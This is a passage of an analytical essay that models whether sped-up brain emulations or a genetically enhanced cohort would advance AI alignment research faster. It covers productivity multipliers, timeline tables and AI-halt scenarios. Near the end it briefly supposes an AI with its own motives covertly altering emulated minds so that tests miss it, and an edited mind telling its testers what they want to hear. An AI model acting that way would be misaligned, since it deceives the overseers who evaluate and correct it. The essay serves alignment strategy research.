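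A small survey of AI researchers suggests a similar figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25. Redwood Research guesses that the best few people at an AI company are about 3 SDs above its median employee. Together, these imply a factor of 1.8 per SD. However, these are SDs within a profession, whose members probably vary less than the general population, so the factor per SD of general ability could be higher.

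The factor probably does not stay constant all the way to 6 SDs. Redwood's essay finds no sign that returns to ability are shrinking near the top of AI research, where the best scientists are far more productive than typical ones. But 6 SDs beyond today's best is a wider range than all the variation anyone has observed, and the essay considers it plausible that returns fall off sharply just past the human range. If the factor were 2 per SD for the first 2 SDs and 1.5 after that, the gain from 6 SDs would be about 20 times instead of 64.

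### If the key idea is out of reach

All these figures assume that enough ordinary work can make up for missing ability. If alignment instead depends on an idea that today's best people have no chance of finding, the rule *m*^*d* × *s* × *N*^*λ* is wrong, because the emulations would not find the idea at any speed or headcount, while the cohort still might.

The emulations have "no chance" only if the problem has a true threshold, not if it is merely very hard. In the test-theory model with a factor of 3 per SD, today's researchers would solve a problem 8 SDs beyond them about once in 6,600 attempts. If an attempt takes ten subjective years, 1,000 originals at a speed-up of 10 could make 10,000 attempts in ten calendar years and would expect 1.5 successes. A cohort 4 SDs ahead could make only 1,000 attempts but would expect 12. The cohort does better, but the emulations still have a good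 chance if their attempts are independent and somebody recognizes the one that works.

Nobody knows whether alignment has such a threshold, so the calculation needs a probability that it does. The chance of finishing in time is a better measure of success than average speed, which gives the emulations extra credit for finishing in one year a job that only had to be done in ten.

Suppose both groups have ten years to work. If there is no threshold, the job would take 1,000 ordinary researchers somewhere between 10 and 10,000 years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Emulations working 100 times faster do 1,000 ordinary years of work, which covers two of the three factors of ten and gives them a 67% chance of finishing. A cohort 4 SDs ahead, at a factor of 2 per SD, does 160 ordinary years of work and has a 40% chance. If there is a threshold, the emulations fail, and a cohort that clears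 it still has the same amount of other work to do.

| Probability of a threshold | Emulations | Cohort +4 SDs, certain to clear it | Cohort +4 SDs, even odds of clearing it | Cohort +6 SDs, certain to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 38% | 60% |
| 25% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 32% | 60% |
| 60% | 27% | 40% | 28% | 60% |
| 80% | 13% | 40% | 24% | 60% |

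A cohort 4 SDs ahead overtakes the emulations when the probability that a threshold exists reaches 40%, or 57% if the cohort has only a 50% chance of clearing it. A cohort 6 SDs ahead overtakes them at about 10%. If the measure is average speed instead, the cohort 4 SDs ahead would need a probability of 84%.

The range of 10 to 10,000 years is a guess, but its width doesn't affect the crossing point as long as both groups' capacities fall inside it. For a cohort that is certain to clear the threshold, the crossing point is

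*p* = 1 − (*d* × log *m*) / log(emulations' lead).

With the hardware-limited lead of 5, this is negative for a cohort 4 SDs ahead. The emulations have only a 23% chance, and the cohort is better even without a threshold.

The modest cohort, 1.8 SDs ahead, is harder to judge. It has an 18% chance if there is no threshold. If there is one, the cohort might not clear it, because its average member would be no more able than the best people alive today. But if its members average 4.8 SDs and vary as much as siblings do, about 50 of the 1,000 would be above 6 SDs, compared with about eight people in the world today. Those 50 are the reason to raise the cohort if one mind is enough to find the idea.

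The disagreement about whether alignment lacks insight is therefore mostly about *p*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen write as though *p* is well above one half, while Leike's plan to build AI researchers as good as people assumes it is low.

### Three imaginary companies

Nobody can check the model against real emulations, but forecasters have estimated the combined effect of speed, number and quality for AI researchers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies that use the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100s running for a year.

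| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company | What a leading company could hire while growing fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced its staff with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 subjective years in each calendar year.

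Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to achieve what SlowCorp achieves in its week. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big a step in the same direction, so he expects a gain of at least 10 times, with a best guess of 20. To show why the steps should be similar, he imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than people and whose engineers are only as good as our median. They could doubt that NormalCorp's faster and better staff would accomplish much more, just as people now doubt that AutomatedCorp would. Unless there is some reason for returns to labor to run out at human speed in particular, our doubt is no better founded than theirs.

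Greenblatt and Lifland raise several objections themselves. People can't get much started in a week, which makes SlowCorp look worse than slowness alone would. The best researchers may also matter much more than the median ones, so that losing them hurts SlowCorp more than having 200,000 researchers that good helps AutomatedCorp. Companies also presumably balance spending on staff against spending on chips, so a large cut to either would hurt more than a large increase would help, just as a farmer loses most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gains little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either staff or chips becoming useless.

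Readers found other weaknesses. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and nobody today would know what to do with them. Much of SlowCorp's handicap would come from using methods designed for a different balance of people and chips. A company that had always worked with SlowCorp's balance would do better, and imagining it gives little sense of how much better AutomatedCorp would do. On the AI Futures Project's site, another reader expected steeply diminishing returns because discovery often depends on conceptual bottlenecks that are hard to divide among many people. Greenblatt and Lifland had also assumed away the problem that copies might think too much alike.

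The multiplying rule gives 50 × 50^0.3, or about 160, before counting any gain in quality, which is much higher than 20. The exponent of 0.3 roughly matches Greenblatt and Lifland's table for the growth from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers. The gap between 160 and 20 must come mainly from experiments, since AutomatedCorp has no more computing power than NormalCorp. If we apply Amdahl's law to the whole gain, a result of 20 is consistent with about 4 or 5% of the work being impossible to shorten with extra labor.

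Kokotajlo and Lifland treat speed, headcount and ability separately. They estimate that running researchers 30 times faster makes progress only 7 times faster, because each one has a thirtieth of the computing power per subjective hour. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Lack of variety among copies then cuts the total by about half, to 26. They give a range of 8 to 139 and describe several inputs as guesses. Another method, which multiplied a longer list of separate improvements, gave 417, which they set aside as too high.

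### Thirty copies of everyone

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of every employee, equally skilled and thinking 30 times faster, were doing the company's research. The copies would have their own computing power, and the supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate. This is the closest published question to the one about emulation, because it concerns unimproved copies of particular people.

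| Researcher | One past project, times faster | Overall AI progress, times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 for the next 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for the next 3 years' worth, about 3 for the next 10 |
| 5 | No figure | 3 for the next 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for the next 10 |

The multiplying rule with an exponent of 0.5 gives 30 × 30^0.5, or about 160, again far above the answers. Most of the five named the time and computing power that experiments take as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. By Amdahl's law, answers of 2 to 20 mean that extra labor can't speed up between 4% and one half of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the typical answer at about 5, which corresponds to a fifth.

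They disagreed about whether the copies could learn more from each experiment. One thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in the results allows. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value and that the copies might find more of those. They also doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones, because some techniques work only at scale. For instance, training on human feedback may not help a model as small as GPT-2.

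Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a small and probably optimistic sample, and Forethought says the sample best represents researchers who expect fast progress. The five also gave inconsistent answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland found that their separate speed-ups for bug-free code, better design and so on multiply to about 14, nearly three times their direct estimates of the overall speed-up. It is hard to guess what a 900-fold increase in labor would do, and either answer may have been too cautious or too generous.

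### What carries over to alignment

Both sets of estimates concern research on making AI more capable, where a model's scores show whether an idea worked. The need to run experiments should also limit the gains from a speed-up in experimental alignment work, but how tightly is uncertain. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland used as one input, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed 40% for researchers at the leading companies. By their method, a thirtyfold speed-up would produce about 14 times as much progress using the safety researchers' figure, instead of 7 times.

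All the copies share the same chips, so the limit on experiments reduces their advantage over the cohort. If a twentieth of the work can't be shortened, as Greenblatt guesses, the emulations' 100-fold lead falls to 17-fold. If better judgement let a cohort 4 SDs ahead avoid the limit by needing fewer experiments, it would keep its 16-fold gain and nearly match the emulations. If its members needed as many experiments as anyone else, its gain would fall to 9-fold.

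| Share that extra labor can't shorten | Emulations' lead | Cohort +4 SDs, same limit | Threshold probability at which the cohort overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16 | 40% |
| 5% | 17 | 9 | 22% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12% |

The last column uses the chance of finishing in ten years and assumes that the cohort is certain to clear the threshold. When experiments limit everyone's progress, the emulations gain less from their speed and number, and a fairly small chance that today's people are missing an essential idea is enough to favor the cohort.

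The emulations would keep most of their lead in theoretical work, which needs few chips, although the companies' experience is weak evidence of how fast that work would go. But anyone who thinks today's theorists lack the necessary concepts should give the threshold a higher probability in theoretical work, where the emulations look strongest.

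## Arrival dates and turning one advantage into the other

The break-even rates compare what each group achieves in a year, as though both could start tomorrow. A group's total contribution also depends on how many years it gets:

contribution = rate × (*T* − *a*).

Here *T* is the year dangerous AI arrives and *a* is the year the group starts work. A group that starts after *T* contributes nothing. Nobody knows these dates, but we can still work out how much a given delay would matter.

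### The cost of growing up

Enhanced children need about two decades to grow up and train. An emulation starts as a trained adult, and at five times human speed it gets fifty subjective years in ten calendar years.

Suppose 1,000 emulations start running in the same year that 1,000 enhanced children are born, and dangerous AI would arrive ten years later unless somebody delayed it. The table gives each group's total contribution by the time dangerous AI arrives, in years of work by 1,000 of today's researchers. Twenty million chips would allow the fivefold lead. The hundredfold lead assumes 100 copies of each original at ten times human speed. The enhanced cohort's output doubles with each SD.

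| Delay to dangerous AI | Emulations, fivefold lead | Emulations, hundredfold lead | Cohort +1.8 SDs | Cohort +4 SDs | Cohort +6 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 years | 150 | 3,000 | 35 | 160 | 640 |
| 30 years | 200 | 4,000 | 70 | 320 | 1,280 |

A ten-year delay doesn't help the cohort, because its members would be only 20 when dangerous AI arrived. With a twenty-year delay, a cohort 4 SDs ahead narrowly passes the emulations that have a fivefold lead. None of these cohorts catches the emulations with a hundredfold lead, however long the delay, because those emulations also do more each year. Allowing only twenty years for growing up favors the cohort, since many scientists are still training in their late twenties. If the children needed 25 years, the cohort's totals would fall by half in the third row and by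 a quarter in the last.

Small differences between these totals don't mean much. If alignment would take today's researchers between 10 and 10,000 years, as guessed earlier, doubling a group's total adds only about 10 percentage points to its chance of finishing, while a group that starts too late has no chance. If solving alignment requires a level of ability that only the cohort has, a delay helps only if it lasts longer than the children's upbringing.

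### If dangerous AI could come in any year

In his August 2026 essay *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen addresses the objection that enhancement is too slow. He concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if general AI arrives within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He thinks current AI systems got most of their abilities by imitating people and show little sign of the general reasoning that produced their training material. The recent AI disproof of a 1931 conjecture is some evidence against this view, although mathematics may suit AI unusually well.

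He then treats the arrival of general AI as a yearly risk. Suppose the chance is 5% each year, given that it hasn't already arrived. Making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 then avoids the chance that AI arrives in between, which is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. At a yearly risk of 10%, that chance is about 1%.

The same method can compare the two routes. With a constant yearly risk *h*, a group that starts work in year *a* can expect to contribute

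rate × (1 − *h*)^*a* / *h*,

so each year of lateness costs it a fraction *h* of its expected contribution. The table shows how far behind the emulations a cohort could start work and still expect to contribute as much, if the emulations have the fivefold lead.

| Yearly risk | Years until arrival is more likely than not | Chance of no arrival during a 20-year upbringing | Longest lag, cohort +4 SDs | Longest lag, cohort +6 SDs |
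|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 67% | 58 years | 126 years |
| 5% | 14 | 36% | 23 years | 50 years |
| 10% | 7 | 12% | 11 years | 24 years |

At a yearly risk of 5%, a 4 SD lead barely makes up for the 20 years it takes to raise the cohort, and at 10% it doesn't. At 5%, the emulations with the hundredfold lead could start work 36 years after the cohort and still expect to contribute as much.

Assuming a constant risk makes sense for someone who has no idea when dangerous AI will arrive. Many people instead expect it soon if current methods can produce it, and much later if they can't. For them the risk falls over time, and a late cohort loses less than in the table, because if dangerous AI hasn't arrived by the time the cohort can help, it is probably still decades away.

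Benson-Tilsen also doubts that enhancing adults would be quicker. Researchers would have to try something on a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for new ways of thinking to develop, and they would then have only one data point. But geneticists can already compare the genomes and abilities of large numbers of living people. He would still join a project to enhance adults if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

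### What a halt would buy

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development" and that AI companies have to shut down first. They argue that even if AI tools helped doctors raise some people well past Einstein's level, those people probably couldn't solve alignment quickly under the pressure of an arms race. They want research into several ways forward during a halt and consider enhancement the most promising.

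The halt would have to be long. In a 2023 essay that the Latin Times quoted, Yudkowsky noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to become as capable as it was then, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long. Children born at the start of a 30-year halt would spend its first 20 years growing up.

Soares's account of research makes speed look even more valuable. He thinks alignment lacks serial time, and expects a handful of serial years at best once early general AI exists. He therefore objects to researchers speeding up AI to get more alignment work done in parallel, because this uses up scarce serial time to gain parallel work, which is plentiful. But an enhanced researcher gets no more serial time than anyone else. If a piece of theory takes 25 serial years, someone born today who starts at 20 finishes it 45 years from now. An emulation running five times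 as fast would take five years, so it could start 40 years from now and finish at the same time. If the enhanced researcher's ability halved the work, the emulation would have to start within about 27 years to finish as soon. Soares presumably favors enhancement anyway because he doubts that many of today's people could do such work at all.

Current proposals for slowing AI tend to involve shorter delays. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends an agreement between the United States and China that would move superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so". A child born in 2027 would be only 13 in 2040, so a cohort would not have time to grow up. The extra ten years would help emulations a great deal if they already existed.

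The plan also outlines a longer shutdown, and a reader asked why it didn't include enhancement. An AI Futures Project author replied that enhancement was only one of several ways the world could become better prepared, along with better public understanding and reliable lie detectors. The author estimated that raising the whole population's intelligence by 3 standard deviations would take at least 40 years, because most parents would wait to see how the first children turned out. The reader answered that allowing time for enhancement would be the purpose of the longer shutdown.

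*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a long halt would leave people exposed to other threats for longer, including engineered pathogens, because an aligned superintelligence could reduce most of those threats. If they carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, a 20-year halt adds about 2% to the total risk. At 1% a year it adds 18%, which is hard to justify unless AI is much more dangerous than that.

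How governments enforced a halt would matter too. One reader of *AI 2040* suggested that governments stop production of the machines that make advanced chips, to shrink the world's stock of fast chips. That would hold back emulations, which run on those chips, far more than enhanced children. A treaty that restricted only AI training would leave the chips available, but inspectors would have to tell a data center full of emulations from one running forbidden AI.

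Benson-Tilsen observes that if only one solution is in sight, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer, so it matters which is easier. A commenter on *We have to upgrade*, an online post about enhancement, had left a neuroscience PhD partly because academics put so many obstacles in the way of research on raising healthy people's abilities. He believes the same effort can lengthen a pause more than it can shorten the research. Neither he nor Benson-Tilsen estimates what it would take to gain a year either way.

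### Routes that bring the deadline closer

Either route might also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen says several people have asked him whether enhancement would produce more brilliant people to build it. *AI 2040* raises the same worry and adds that smarter people would build it sooner. Enhanced children would have to grow up before they could speed anything up, though, so this harm would come late.

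The danger from emulation comes earlier. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all of the problem would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. Most projects that made progress would stop in that range.

In the formula, a year lost at the start counts the same as a year lost at the end. If emulation research moved dangerous AI forward by five years, emulations with a fivefold lead would lose 25 years of today's research, and a cohort 4 SDs ahead that was already at work would lose 80. A failed emulation project could therefore do most of its damage to the smarter-human route.

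### Letting early AI build the emulations

In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) doubts that enhancement will help much before general AI arrives. Genetic engineering takes decades to have an effect, so he considers it relevant only if AI progress is slow. He thinks enhanced people could keep up with self-improving AI for a few weeks or months at most. Any benefit would come mainly from better early decisions, such as those about aligning the first general AI.

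One weakness of multiplying a rate by a number of years is that it counts every year's work equally. A few people with unusually good judgment in the year when a company decides whether to trust its new AI might matter more than a decade of papers, but only if they were adults by then.

Shulman is more hopeful about emulation because advanced AI could develop it quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers. At that pace, emulation research that would otherwise take 30 years would take three. AI could also speed up the biological research behind enhancement, but enhanced children would still take many years to grow up.

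But an AI able to solve the neuroscience may already be dangerous. Shulman's order of events works only if developers stop for a few years at the point where their AI is useful and still controllable. They would also have to check that the emulations were faithful, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a simulated brain is still the same person. An AI with motives of its own could alter a mind in ways that short tests would miss.

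### Making emulations smarter

An emulation's owners could try to raise its ability directly. *Superintelligence 5* lists easy, non-destructive editing among the advantages of digital minds, and Shulman thinks emulations could grow step by step into enormous minds of human origin. If each SD doubles output, even a modest gain of 2 SDs would turn a fivefold lead into a twentyfold one, more than the sixteenfold lead of a cohort 4 SDs up.

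Engineers would copy a saved mind, change one feature in the copy, such as how quickly its synapses strengthen, and give both versions the same problems. This would remove several of the obstacles that Benson-Tilsen sees in experiments on living adults. The unedited copy would be a better control than an identical twin. Engineers could restore both copies to their saved states between tests, so practice on one test wouldn't inflate scores on the next. Edits could reach every cell because no skull or immune system would be in the way.

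Short tests would be cheap. At $8,000 per subjective hour and a speed-up of 5, an eight-hour test costs $64,000 and takes about an hour and a half, so a project could try 1,000 edits for $64 million. But an emulation, like a living adult, may need a year to develop a new way of thinking. A test lasting a full subjective year costs about $70 million and takes ten weeks, and 1,000 such tests would cost $70 billion. Engineers would probably screen many edits briefly and follow only a few for longer, so they would miss any that helped slowly.

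To know which edits to try, someone would still have to work out what makes a brain smarter, as *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes. Genetic scores for intelligence are little use here because much of the genetic variation in ability acts through early brain development, which is over by the time an adult is scanned. Comparing scans of many people might give better clues. A commenter on *We have to upgrade* cites research finding that people with higher IQs tend to have larger and more complex dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. Larger dendrites may cause high ability or merely accompany it, and somebody could test this by enlarging them in an emulation.

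Adding neurons is another possibility, since an emulation's size isn't limited by a skull. Doubling the number of synapses would roughly double the chips needed to store them. The new neurons would also have to form useful connections with a brain that had finished growing, and nobody knows how to make them do that.

Editing could also corrupt the emulation's motives, which are its main advantage over AI. If engineers kept every edit that raised test scores, they would also keep any side effects on character, and a smarter copy would be better at telling its testers what they wanted to hear. The unedited original could help judge small changes, since no one would know that mind better, but after many rounds of editing the copy might be too intelligent for the original to assess.

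### Giving the cohort speed

Enhanced researchers could work on emulation and then be emulated themselves. A thousand emulated minds 4 SDs ahead, each running at five times human speed, would work 80 times as fast as today's researchers, compared with 16 times for the living cohort.

Suppose emulation would otherwise arrive *L* years after the first enhanced children are born, and that they quadruple the pace of research once they grow up. That is roughly what a cohort 4 SDs ahead would manage if experiments it couldn't shorten took up a fifth of the work. Emulation would then arrive after

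20 + (*L* − 20)/4 years.

Emulation arrives after 22.5 years if *L* is 30, and after 30 years if *L* is 60. If emulation was less than 20 years away to begin with, the cohort doesn't change when it arrives.

Scanning them would be harder to arrange. The best-developed methods need a preserved brain, and about one in a thousand people in their twenties dies each year, mostly suddenly. A cohort of 1,000 might therefore supply about one brain a year, if someone could preserve it in time. Scanning living brains would avoid this problem, but no current method can do it in nearly enough detail.

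### Equal reach with a deadline

These conversions test Bostrom's claim that speed, number and quality have the same indirect reach. Suppose each conversion takes *K* years of work by 1,000 of today's researchers. Counting from the year the emulations start and the children are born, emulations with a fivefold lead would finish in *K*/5 years, and a cohort 4 SDs ahead would finish in 20 + *K*/16 years.

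| Work needed (*K*) | Emulations gain ability after | Cohort gains speed after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 10 years | 23 years |
| 100 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| 200 years | 40 years | 32 years |

The two groups break even at about 145 years of work, which either would finish after 29 calendar years. If dangerous AI is 15 years away, only the emulations could turn their advantage into the other group's in time, and only if that took less than 75 years of work. Bostrom's equivalence holds for groups with unlimited time, but a deadline favors whichever group can start first.

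The two conversions also involve different kinds of work. Building emulations mostly means scanning brains, measuring how neurons change over time and writing software, and neuroscientists already know roughly how to start. Making an emulation smarter may require an understanding of intelligence that nobody has, in which case the copies could lack the ability they need to improve themselves.

They might get there without understanding, by trying many small changes against a scored test, as AI agents already do. This would produce a mind better at the problems on the test. It is much harder to score whether that mind would also be better at recognizing a sound theory of alignment.
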